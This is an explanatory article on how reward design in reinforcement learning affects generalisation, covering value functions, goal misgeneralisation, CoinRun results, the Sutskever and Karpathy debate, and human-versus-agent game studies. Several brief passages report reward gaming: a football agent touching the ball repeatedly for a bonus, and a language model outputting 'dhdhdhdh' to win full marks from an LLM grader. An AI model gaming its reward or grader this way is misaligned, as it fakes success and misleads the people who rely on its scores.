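# How reward signals shape generalisation in reinforcement learning agents

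## What reward, value and generalisation mean

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error from a numerical score. The agent acts in an environment, such as a video game, a robot's workspace or a set of mathematics problems, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Engineers have used it to build game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models. The agent can receive the score once at the end of a task or in parts along the way, or the score can be calculated from the agent's own experience. This choice affects how fast an agent learns. It is harder to determine whether it also affects how well the agent handles tasks outside its training, and doing so requires exact definitions of a few words whose meanings overlap in ordinary speech.

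### Agent, policy and return

At each step the agent is in a state, meaning everything about the present situation that matters for what happens next, and it takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, the reward, which is often zero. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, and π(a|s) is the probability that it takes action a in state s. In current work the policy is usually a neural network, whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. A rollout is one complete attempt at a task.

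Training aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from the present step to the end of the rollout, with later rewards counting for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a book-length overview of the field, writes it as

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps ahead is worth 0.86 now, and one that lies 17 steps ahead is worth 0.84. Discounting therefore favours the shorter route.

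In the standard test task DoorKey, for example, an agent in a room with a floor of squares must pick up a key, open a locked door to a second room and reach a goal square. It gets a reward of +1 on arrival and nothing before. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021) describes a version in which the positions of the wall, door, key, agent and goal change at random between rollouts. *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a variant that gives a smaller reward the longer the agent takes.

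Suppose that in one rollout the agent takes the key at step 5, opens the door at step 9 and arrives at step 15. How does that single +1 change the policy? The first policy-gradient method, Ronald Williams's REINFORCE algorithm of 1992, waits until the rollout is over and then applies this update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^{t}\, G_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

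The arrow means "replace the old parameters with". The sum runs over the steps of the rollout, from 0 to the last step T, and $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and action at step t. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the direction in which to change the parameters to make action $a_t$ more probable in state $s_t$. The return $G_t$ sets how large that change is, $\gamma^t$ discounts it, and the learning rate η is a small number that scales the whole update.

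In the key-and-door rollout, only the last reward is non-zero, so $G_t$ is $\gamma^{15-t}$ and the weight $\gamma^t G_t$ is $\gamma^{15}$, or 0.86, at every step. A pointless turn at step 3 therefore gets the same weight as picking up the key at step 5. A failed rollout has a return of zero and produces no update. Useful actions are reinforced more than useless ones only over many rollouts, because they occur more often in successful ones. Working out which actions deserve credit is called the credit assignment problem, and it is a large part of why people look for richer signals than one score at the end.

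### Reward is paid, value is predicted

The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state if it keeps following its policy: $V_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$. At step 9 the agent stands at the door with the key in hand, and its reward so far is zero. If its policy reliably finishes the task in six more steps, the value of that state is 0.94. If the agent gets lost half the time after the door, the value is about 0.47. The reward function is the same in both cases, but the predicted return differs. In practice, a second network, the critic, has to learn this prediction while the policy is still changing, so the prediction can be wrong.

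The advantage of an action is how much better it does than the policy's average in that state. If opening the door leads to success nine times in ten, wandering off leads to success five times in ten, and the policy does each half the time, then the state is worth 0.7, ignoring discounting. Opening the door has an advantage of +0.2 and wandering off has −0.2. Many algorithms use the advantage instead of $G_t$ in the update. Murphy shows that subtracting the value makes the update less noisy without changing its average direction. It also means that the update can make a poor choice less likely even in a rollout that ended well.

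### End-of-task, process and intrinsic reward

The +1 on arrival is an end-of-task reward. It is also sparse, meaning that almost every state and action gives zero reward. An agent that moves at random may need many rollouts before it first takes the key, opens the door and reaches the square, and until then there is no reward for the update above to use.

A process reward pays for intermediate steps, say 0.2 for taking the key and 0.2 for opening the door. A rollout that ends just past the door now teaches the agent something. The price is that somebody has to decide which steps deserve payment, and the agent may then collect the payments and neglect the task. Murphy's example is a football-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and learns to touch it over and over. In the grid, the equivalent is to drop the key and pick it up again for another 0.2. (One family of extra rewards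 provably avoids this.)

An intrinsic reward is based on the agent's own experience, regardless of whether it succeeds at the task. A simple version gives a reward of $1/\sqrt{n}$ the nth time the agent enters a situation, so opening the door gives 1 the first time and 0.1 the hundredth. Nobody has to know in advance that doors matter, but while both are new, the agent gets the same reward for reaching an empty corner as for opening the door.

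A value function predicts the rewards the designer has chosen and adds no reward of its own. Even when the only reward is a single +1, a good critic can still guide the agent at each step, because the predicted value rises from 0.86 at the start to 0.94 at the door while the environment gives no reward.

### Three senses of generalisation

*Robust Successor Features* (Nikulski, Jonsson and colleagues, 2026) defines generalisation in reinforcement learning as close-to-optimal behaviour on unseen tasks after training on a different set of tasks. The difficult term is "unseen", which covers at least three situations.

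The mildest test of generalisation is a new instance of the same task, with the same key, door and square in a different arrangement. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes each instance by a context, such as the random number a game uses to build a level. The context stays fixed during a rollout, and the experimenter trains the agent on some contexts and tests it on others. In Procgen, a widely used set of games with computer-generated levels, experimenters normally train agents on 200 levels and then test them on the full range without further training.

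A new kind of task changes more than the arrangement. It may change the reward, as when the agent has to fetch a ball from the second room, or the rules of the environment, as when doors open with a push. Nikulski and colleagues point out that work on transfer has mostly dealt with changes of reward alone. No algorithm can make transfer work when what the agent has learned is irrelevant to the new task. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an agent that has learned long division and now has to navigate.

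The remaining sense concerns goals. If the goal square is in the bottom-right corner of every training grid, "reach the goal square" and "reach the bottom-right corner" earn identical rewards. If the square is then moved, an agent that takes the key, opens the door and walks to the empty corner has kept its skill but not the intended goal. This is goal misgeneralisation. *CoinRun* (2023) defines it using a second, lookalike reward. The agent behaves as if it is maximising the lookalike in every environment, but this coincides with maximising the true reward only in the training environments. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) stresses that this failure can occur even when the reward is perfectly specified. It can't be identified from a test score alone, because an agent that walks to the empty corner and one that never finds the key both score zero.

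### The generalisation gap and sample efficiency

The usual measure is the generalisation gap, the average return on training instances minus the average return on test instances:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = R(\pi, \text{training}) - R(\pi, \text{test})$$

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, measured generalisation with CoinRun, a platform game that gives a reward only for collecting the coin at the end of a level. They varied the number of training levels and compared two image-processing networks, the three-layer Nature-CNN and the deeper IMPALA-CNN. The figures are the percentages of levels the agents solved.

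| Training levels | Nature-CNN, training | Nature-CNN, new levels | IMPALA-CNN, training | IMPALA-CNN, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 97.8 | 90.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

With 100 levels the gap is about 33 points for either network.

An agent can have a small generalisation gap because it performs badly everywhere. One that acts at random, for example, has a gap near zero. Kirk and colleagues therefore want test performance reported first, with the gap only as a supplement. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, also compares training and test scores with those of a random agent on the same levels. In the Procgen game heist, longer training raised the score on training levels to 6.94, compared with 3.54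 for random play. It did not change the score on new levels, so none of what the agents had learned carried over. Scores also depend on how agents choose actions during testing. In the game miner, agents scored 5.93 on new levels when they sampled actions from the policy's probabilities, but 0.60, below random play, when they always took the most probable action.

Sample efficiency is distinct from generalisation and measures how few rollouts an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. If one agent masters its training grids in 10,000 rollouts and another in 100,000, and both then solve 60% of new grids, the first is ten times as efficient but generalises no better. The two often improve together, as they did for IMPALA-CNN, but Cobbe and colleagues warn that they need not. They think well-chosen training settings may speed up learning but are less likely to help on new levels.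 Much of the literature reports scores on the benchmarks that agents trained on. In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) argues that every paper proposing a new algorithm still makes an implicit claim about generalisation, because nobody cares about the benchmarks for their own sake. He considers such scores only the weakest evidence for that claim.

### Why training reward leaves other behaviour open

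Suppose an agent trains on 50 layouts of the key-and-door grid until it succeeds every time. At least two policies could produce this result. With a searching policy, the agent finds the key, carries it to the door and heads for the goal square. With a replaying policy, it recognises the layout from the position of the dividing wall and runs through a stored list of moves. If both policies take the same number of steps, they earn the same return on all 50 layouts. On a new layout with the wall in a familiar place but the key somewhere else, an agent with the searching policy still succeeds, while one with the replaying policy walks to an empty square and ends up at a locked door.

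The training reward does not distinguish the two policies. The sum in the update formula covers only states that the agent visited, and behaviour in other states changes as a by-product because every state shares the same parameters. More training on the same layouts does not help. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* notes that even with infinite data and computation, an agent would only learn to solve the training task. More frequent rewards do not help either. If the agent also receives 0.2 for the key and 0.2 for the door, both policies receive these rewards at the same moments. A novelty bonus would also be the same for both, since they pass through the same states.

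The training reward can even favour the replaying policy over the searching one. If the agent sees only part of the room, the searching policy may spend two steps looking around while the replaying policy goes straight to the key, giving returns of 0.84 and 0.86 respectively. In *Instance-based Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Bertran, Martinez and colleagues (2020) show mathematically that reusing a fixed set of levels pushes agents towards level-specific speed-running. The policies that would generalise are suboptimal on the training set. *Bridging Performance and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning for Agile Flight* (2026) found that drone-racing policies trained on a single track in effect memorise one trajectory. On an unfamiliar track, one of them turned right and crashed because its training track had begun with a right turn.

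Factors other than the reward mostly decide between the candidates. One is the amount and variety of data. A network can store 50 lists of moves much more easily than 16,000, and in CoinRun the gap nearly closes with 16,000 levels. Architecture also matters. With 500 levels, the two networks differ by about one point in training and by ten on new levels, though with only 100 levels the deeper network gains nothing. Prior training should matter too, since a network that can already recognise keys in pictures starts closer to the searching policy. Robot policies that start from a pretrained model show the combined effect of data and algorithm. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), training on few tasks often made performance on others worse. With more tasks and methods that use a critic, success rose by up to 58 percentage points in new scenes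 and up to 39 when the object changed too.

Chance sometimes determines how an agent generalises. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, changing only the random seed. Some agents later preferred a green line to a yellow gem, while others preferred the gem.

The form of the reward can still affect generalisation indirectly. It influences which states the agent visits, and so which states its updates cover. *Explore-Go* (2024) points out that an agent in a single task has to act well only along its best routes. In the paper's small grid example, an agent trained on all the states it could reach also coped with background colours it had never seen. A designer can also choose the reward to help the agent with new tasks. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (2019)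 is motivated by the concern that a bare success-or-failure score can reinforce attempts that succeeded by accident, which would hurt performance on unseen cases. It proposes learning an additional reward and judging that reward by how well the resulting policy does on examples kept out of training.

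## The argument that end-of-task reward generalises worse than human learning

Companies usually train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, across a vast collection of text. In reinforcement learning, the model then attempts tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics problems, and a program scores each finished attempt.

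Late in 2025 two prominent researchers criticised that way of scoring. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, did so in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025). Andrej Karpathy, another early member of OpenAI, had made a related complaint to Patel a month earlier. Their remarks combine into an argument with four premises:

1. An end-of-task reward gives the agent a single number for a long attempt.
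2. People judge how they are doing as they go along.
3. People generalise better than trained models.
4. People generalise better because they judge their progress along the way.

Neither man lays it out like this, and Sutskever takes back much of the last step.

Sutskever says a model may take hundreds of thousands of actions or thoughts before it produces a solution. The grade on that solution is then the training signal for all of them, so the model learns nothing until it has finished. Karpathy gives the example of a hundred attempts at one problem, three of which reach the correct answer. Training makes every token in those three more likely, including any mistakes made along the way. He calls this "sucking supervision through a straw". It is the same credit assignment problem as in the key-and-door grid, on a far larger scale. Karpathy still considers the method better than imitating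 human examples, the earlier method, because a model that learns from rewards can find solutions no person would have shown it.

### How much a pass-or-fail score can teach

Information theory makes the claim about a single number exact. An event with probability q carries −log₂ q bits of information, so a surprising result tells the agent more than an expected one. If the agent passes with probability p, a pass-or-fail score carries on average

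$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits per attempt. At a pass rate of 50% this comes to 1 bit, the maximum. At 1%, a pass carries 6.6 bits but happens once in a hundred attempts, and a failure, which the agent could have expected, carries 0.014 bits. The average is 0.08. An agent that passes 99% of the time is no better off, since the formula gives the same value for p and 1 − p.

Suppose an agent picks at random from several equally likely answers to a question. A teacher can tell it either whether the pick was right or what the right answer is.

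| Possible answers | Pass rate | Bits from "right" or "wrong" | Bits from the answer itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.47 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.08 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.01 | 10.0 |

When a task has only two possible answers, a right-or-wrong score provides as much information as the correct answer, because ruling out one answer identifies the other. As the task gets harder, the information in the score falls further below the information in the answer. In Karpathy's example, where the pass rate is 3%, the hundred scores together provide at most about 19 bits.

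Toby Ord, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), compares how much information per token a language model receives in pretraining and in reinforcement learning. Picking out one token from a vocabulary of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, but most text is fairly predictable to a model that is well into pretraining, so he estimates that each token provides about 3 bits. For reinforcement learning, he uses DeepSeek's R1 model, which generated about 12,000 tokens per problem on a mathematics competition, and 23,000 in a later version. At those lengths, a pass-or-fail score provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. For software tasks that take a person an hour and a half, he guesses that each attempt produces a million tokens, so the score provides less than 1 bit per million tokens.

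Ord points out that these are upper limits, and a model may learn less from either source. A score that gives partial credit could carry more than 1 bit, though he doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from it. Some bits are also more useful than others, since whether an attempt succeeded always matters to the task, while the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board hardly matters.

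The premise about a single number therefore holds by a very wide margin for plain pass-or-fail rewards. It establishes a limit on how much an agent can learn per attempt, which is its sample efficiency. H(p) depends only on the pass rate in training, not on anything about tasks outside training.

### Few bits, all aimed at the task

A low information rate might even help. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), an essay its author labels speculative, notes that reinforcement learning can visibly improve a language model in as few as ten training steps. Training the model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well, even though it provides a signal on every token. The essay's explanation is that the pass-or-fail bit is entirely about success at the task, while most of the bits in next-token prediction concern details that don't affect the result.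 On this account, reinforcement learning moves the parameters a short distance in a very precise direction, so performance on the trained task improves sharply while the model's other skills stay the same or get slightly worse.

On this view, a coarse reward may have two advantages. It leaves less room for memorising, because storing one of 100 equally likely answers takes 6.6 bits and a failed guess supplies only 0.014 bits. It may also overwrite less of what the model already knew, and researchers have since measured this overwriting directly.

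Both advantages have limits. Small amounts of information add up over millions of attempts, and the CoinRun agents trained on few levels learned habits specific to those levels even though the coin was their only reward. Keeping old skills also does not by itself make a model better at new tasks.

Ord draws the opposite conclusion from the same arithmetic. He hypothesises that the shortage of information reduces the breadth of a model's abilities but not their depth. Pretraining covers every topic people have written about, so in the years of GPT-3 and GPT-4, models that scored higher on one topic also improved on topics nobody had tested. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, improves performance on the topics a company selects. He recalls that when DeepMind trained agents on Atari video games, practice on one game usually interfered with learning another, and that its superhuman Go system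 could not have played noughts and crosses.

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* accepts that the gains from reinforcement learning stay local but argues that pretraining is not fundamentally different. Predicting text amounts to practising an enormous number of small tasks, which makes the model appear to generalise far. If this is right, pretraining's breadth comes from the variety of its tasks, and the number of bits per token matters less than Ord thinks.

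### How people judge their own progress

Sutskever uses value functions to explain how people learn. A chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends. Someone who follows a line of proof for a thousand steps and sees that it leads nowhere can immediately learn not to start down that line again. His main example is a teenager learning to drive, who gets no score but immediately senses how badly it is going, and can drive after ten hours of practice.

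Karpathy agrees that people don't learn from a bare final score, but he has a different account of what they do instead. He says that after solving a problem, people go back over it and work out which parts they did well or badly. In October 2025 he saw nothing equivalent in language models, only early papers that attempted it. He also doubts that people use reinforcement learning much for intellectual work, and would limit its role to motor skills such as throwing a ball through a hoop.

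Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, gave Patel a third account in September 2025. Patel had asked how anyone could learn from founding a company, where the payoff might take ten years. Sutton answered with temporal difference learning, which trains a value function on the changes in its own predictions. When the founder makes progress, the predicted chance of success goes up, and that rise immediately reinforces the step that caused it. But he added that the founder learns only a small part from reward and most from acting and seeing what happens, which builds a model of how the world responds.

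Sutton's addition weakens the argument, because if people learn most of what they know from observation, a person and a language model that both received one score per task would still learn very different amounts. The contrast between people and machines is also less sharp than it sounds. The method Sutskever calls naive has no critic, but an agent trained with one gets estimates of its progress during the task.

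Using a language model as a grader during training is difficult because the model being trained can find outputs that the grader wrongly rewards. Karpathy describes a project in which one language model graded another's mathematics. The rewards suddenly jumped to perfect, but the solutions began sensibly and then trailed off into "dhdhdhdh", a string that was absent from the grader's training data and received full marks. Engineers can add that string to the training data, but the new grader will have other weaknesses. Karpathy expects such a grader to work for ten or twenty training steps, but not for a thousand.

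Sutskever calls it "super obvious" that people generalise better than models, but he offers illustrations and no measurements. In one, a coding model fixes a bug by introducing a second, then fixes the second by bringing back the first. Patel separates two complaints within this claim. The first is again about sample efficiency, since models need far more data than people do. The second is that models are harder to teach, because a mentor can show a junior researcher how to think without setting up a checkable reward for each lesson. Both interviews concern the models of 2025. Comparing models with people requires tests that give both the same unfamiliar tasks.

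### From the signal to generalisation

The weakest premise links the reward signal to generalisation, and Sutskever himself gives the main reason to doubt it. He tells Patel that value functions should make reinforcement learning more efficient, but that anything you can do with one you can do without, "just more slowly". He then turns to what he considers the more fundamental problem, that the models generalise dramatically worse than people.

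The mathematics partly supports the view that an agent trained without a value function learns the same thing more slowly. When a value function only reduces noise in the update, agents trained with and without it follow the same average direction and have no obvious reason to generalise differently once both have converged. But many algorithms use the value function's predictions in place of rewards not yet received, and errors in those predictions change the average direction. Learning can also be so slow that it never gets started. An agent that passes one attempt in a million but has a budget of ten thousand attempts will probably learn nothing from a final score.

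Later in the interview, Sutskever comes closer to the premise he had played down. Patel asks for a single explanation of why people need fewer examples and less supervision, and cope better with surprises. Sutskever answers that people have a value function, which he calls extremely robust, apart from a few exceptions involving addiction.

Appealing to a value function doesn't solve the problem, because a value function is itself a learned prediction and has to generalise before it can guide behaviour in a new situation. Suppose a critic in the key-and-door grid has learned to recognise the 50 training layouts by the position of the wall. On a new layout with the wall in a familiar position, it will predict success while the agent walks towards an empty square. A person's sense of progress would be more useful there, but the fact that people have one doesn't explain why it generalises.

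DeepMind's Atari agents are an example of the same difficulty. Unlike a language model scored only at the end of a task, they received points throughout play and chose their moves with a learned value function, but each agent was still specialised in one game.

### The rival explanations

Sutskever offers several other reasons for poor generalisation. One, which he calls whimsical, is that reinforcement learning makes models too single-minded and narrowly focused. He doesn't say whether a richer reward would fix that.

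Sutskever takes the choice of training tasks more seriously as an explanation. Pretraining needed all the available text, so nobody had to choose what to include. With reinforcement learning, somebody must decide which tasks to build, and he has heard that every company has teams building them. Those teams want the next model to score well on public tests at release, so they build tasks that resemble the tests. The model then does well on the tests and disappoints elsewhere. Sutskever acknowledges that this explanation depends on models generalising poorly to begin with, because a model that generalised well would still do well elsewhere after training on a narrow range of tasks.

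Sutskever describes two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, working through all the problems and memorising the techniques, and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Asked who will have the better career, Patel picks the second, and Sutskever agrees. He compares models to a more extreme version of the first student, since companies gather every existing competition problem and then generate variations.

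The example fits badly with a theory about reward. Both students practise on the same kind of problem and presumably get the same kind of feedback, so the reward signal can't explain the difference between them. The example also doesn't show that the long practice did harm, because the student who excels after 100 hours was probably more able at the start. Sutskever says that this student has "it", but that doesn't explain the difference.

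Evolution might explain why people generalise better. Our ancestors needed to see and move for hundreds of millions of years, so people may inherit much of what they need for both. Sutskever thinks that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, though he had spent most of his childhood at home. Karpathy gives the example of a zebra, which runs after its mother within minutes of birth. He calls pretraining a "crappy evolution", a practical substitute that gives a model something to start from. Sutskever doubts that inheritance explains everything, because people also learn mathematics and programming well, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. This is some evidence that inheritance isn't the full explanation, but people can use older, inherited abilities to learn new skills.

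He thinks the remaining explanation is that people have a better way of learning. He believes a machine-learning principle lies behind it and has opinions about what it is, but says that circumstances make it hard to discuss. Nobody can test the principle until he names it. He also allows that human neurons may do more computation than people think, which could be an obstacle.

Karpathy suggests that people generalise well partly because their memory is poor. A language model can recite a random string after seeing it once or twice in training, but people can't, so they have to look for patterns. He would like to remove much of the knowledge stored in models and keep what he calls the cognitive core, the part that solves problems.

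If the reward signal is the problem, a better reward on the same tasks should improve performance on new ones, but if the training tasks are too narrow, a wider range should help even with the same reward. CoinRun is a small test of the second explanation. Training on more levels nearly closed the generalisation gap without changing the reward, but the new levels were all from one game, and Sutskever is worried about new kinds of task.

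### "Reward is enough" and its critics

David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton took a far more hopeful view of reward in their 2021 paper *Reward is enough*. They proposed that intelligence and its abilities, including generalisation, can be understood as serving to maximise an agent's reward. As Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) recount the argument in *Scalar reward is not enough*, an agent in a single complex environment keeps running into situations unlike its past ones and must generalise to keep earning reward. The reward can be very simple because the richness of the environment creates the need to generalise.

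In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that a simple goal in a complex world may demand a wide variety of skills, so even one reward signal, pursued effectively enough, might produce broad competence. They argue that language models fail to adapt because their episodes are short. A model answers a question, the episode ends, and little or nothing carries over to the next. They want agents to learn from one stream of experience that lasts for years, with rewards based on measurable consequences. A tutoring agent, for example, would be rewarded for exam results instead of a human rater's opinion of its teaching.

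Their best evidence is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a formal proof checker. Olympiad problems are new each year, so the program generalised to problems it had not trained on, but only within one kind of task.

The hypothesis conflicts with Sutskever's complaint less than the title suggests, because it concerns what an agent aims at and does not specify how often the reward arrives or how much experience the agent needs. Silver and Sutton also regret that training language models on human preferences bypassed value functions.

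Vamplew and colleagues argue against using a single number as the reward. They accept that such a reward can teach an agent to cope with variations in its situation, but not with new tasks, because an agent that has only seen its current reward has no basis for adjusting when the reward changes. If it instead received separate scores for, say, taking the key, opening the door and fetching a ball, it could learn about all of them at once and switch almost immediately when their importance changed. The objection applies equally to a single number given at every step, so it does not support more frequent reward. Separate scores would also help only with the goals the designer thought to include.

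Steven Byrnes, in *Reward Is Not Enough*, argues that the 2021 paper blurs two processes. If "reward" means reproductive success over evolutionary time, he accepts that maximising it was enough to produce intelligence, since human intelligence evolved. If it means the signal that trains one brain during one life, he thinks the claim is mostly false. He imagines a camper who wakes to a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. If that experience adjusted every part of his brain to make such experiences rarer, he would become less keen on camping, as intended, but also less inclined to open his eyes at a scuttling sound and less able to recognise a spider. Byrnes argues that brains avoid this by training perception on prediction instead of the main reward. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, rejects the paper's hypothesis more broadly and argues that reward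 maximisation cannot explain generalisation, among other things.

Sutton himself doubts that present systems generalise well. He told Patel that "we're not seeing transfer anywhere", and he blames the learning algorithm. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, finds a solution to the training problems, but nothing in it favours solutions that generalise well over those that generalise badly, such as the searching policy over the replaying one. Researchers tinker until they get one that generalises well. In July 2026 Sutton left his post to found a company, Oak Lab. According to Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, he called current deep-learning methods "weak and inefficient" and said they need fundamentally new ideas.

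## How people and trained agents compare on unfamiliar tasks

Sutskever claimed that people generalise better than models but offered no measurements. Researchers had already compared the two on video games. The rules of a new game are unfamiliar to both, and the experimenter can count how many actions each needs.

### Learning a game from scratch

*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) compared how 300 people and several programs played 90 simple games. Each game had four to six levels with the same rules but different layouts. The participants knew only which keyboard keys they could press and that they should work out how each game worked. Every object was a plain coloured block, so nobody could recognise a key or a monster by its picture.

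The main program for comparison was DDQN, which learns to predict the return from each possible action and mostly takes the action with the highest prediction. It therefore has a learned value function, but it began every game untrained. The experimenters measured learning efficiency as

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{levels in the game}} \times \frac{\text{levels completed}}{\text{steps taken}}$$

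By this measure, DDQN was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 of the 90 games, and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. Rainbow, a more refined related algorithm, did no better on average. People generally finished the games within 1,000 actions, while DDQN was still choosing actions at random at that point. In the game Bait, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key. The median person solved all five levels in under 1,000 steps. DDQN took 250,000 steps to solve two levels and did not solve the other three within a million.

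Most of that difference is sample efficiency, but DDQN also failed to generalise in one game, Butterflies. The player has to catch butterflies before they touch all the cocoons. DDQN solved the first four levels in as few as 20,000 steps. People had no trouble with the last level, but DDQN failed it for the rest of its million steps because the obstacles had a slightly different shape.

Tsividis and colleagues also built an agent called EMPA, which learns the rules of a game and uses them to plan. EMPA receives a list of the objects and their positions. It considers many possible sets of rules, favours those that best predict what it has seen, and simulates the results of its actions before it moves. On 79 of the 90 games, its learning efficiency was between one tenth and ten times that of people.

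When EMPA plans, it gives each future it imagines extra reward for reaching a goal, for reaching a subgoal such as picking up the key, and for moving closer to either. Its goals include seeing two kinds of object touch for the first time, because that reveals a rule. When the experimenters removed the rewards for subgoals or for moving closer, EMPA could not solve any levels in some games. When they replaced its planned exploration with random actions, it failed wherever the player had to do several things in order before seeing any reward.

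Richer rewards clearly helped this agent, but it could calculate them only because it had a model of the rules. DDQN has no such model and no way to infer that a key is a step towards a door. EMPA also started with a great deal of knowledge. Its designers built in the ideas that objects affect each other on contact and that a player wins or loses when the count of some object reaches zero, and they had it write its rules in a version of the language that defined the games. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in environments that fit the agent's assumptions less closely.

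### How much people already know

In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people's existing assumptions help them play a game. They built a platform game in which the player climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, takes a key and reaches a door. The only reward is +1 at the door. They then changed the graphics to remove familiar cues, but kept the layout, reward and shortest route the same. A different group of 120 people played each version without being told the goal.

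| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Distinct states visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Objects drawn as plain blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Empty space drawn to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Objects with misleading pictures, such as coins for enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| As with the disguised empty space, but every platform and ladder looks different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
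| Plain-block objects hidden among decoy blocks | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| All of these cues hidden | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

With every cue hidden, people took about eleven times as long to reach the same single reward at the end. Many gave up, and the experimenters had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep them playing. Some said they could finish only by memorising the game.

The cues seem to help people guess where the reward is. In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door, but when both were plain blocks, only 42 of 120 did. Knowing what a key is for mattered less than noticing that something is an object. This fits the other experiment, where people learned quickly from plain blocks that still stood out from the background.

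Reinforcement learning agents could not solve the full game, so Dubey and colleagues tested one with a built-in reward for curiosity on a smaller version. People needed about 3,000 key presses to finish this version, or 6,500 after a change of graphics. The agent needed about 4 million in both cases. It slowed down markedly only when similar things no longer looked alike, probably because its image-processing network is built on the assumption that they do.

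Even so, prior knowledge may not explain the whole difference. At the rate people pressed keys in the smaller game, 20 minutes is roughly 60,000 presses, far fewer than the agent's 4 million on an easier task. But those players still knew that things fall and that the left arrow moves a character left. Dubey and colleagues also tried a version with gravity reversed and the keys scrambled, and found it extremely hard to finish, although they had designed the game and played an earlier version hundreds of times.

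Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, a robot and a princess stood on the screen and the designers hid rewards in the empty space. All 30 people assumed the princess was the goal and walked straight to her, which ended the game. An agent moving at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

### ARC-AGI-3

DDQN and the curiosity agent learned each game from scratch. A language model is already trained when it starts playing, so its performance on an unfamiliar game depends on how well that training carries over. ARC-AGI-3 tests this with 135 games made by the ARC Prize Foundation. According to the paper that introduced it, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), 110 of the games are private, and the designers made these harder than the public games and deliberately different from them.

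At each turn the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and presses a key or selects a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal. The games avoid words, numbers and recognisable pictures. According to OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores*, a model sees only the grid and its current level number, not its score. Its only sure sign of success is reaching the next level, so feedback is nearly as sparse as in the key-and-door grid.

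The score for a level compares the number of actions a person needs, h, with the number the agent took, a:

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25% of the credit, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. A cap limits the extra credit for using fewer actions than the person. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first level is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last a third. Only actions in the game count, and *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that a model can therefore reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

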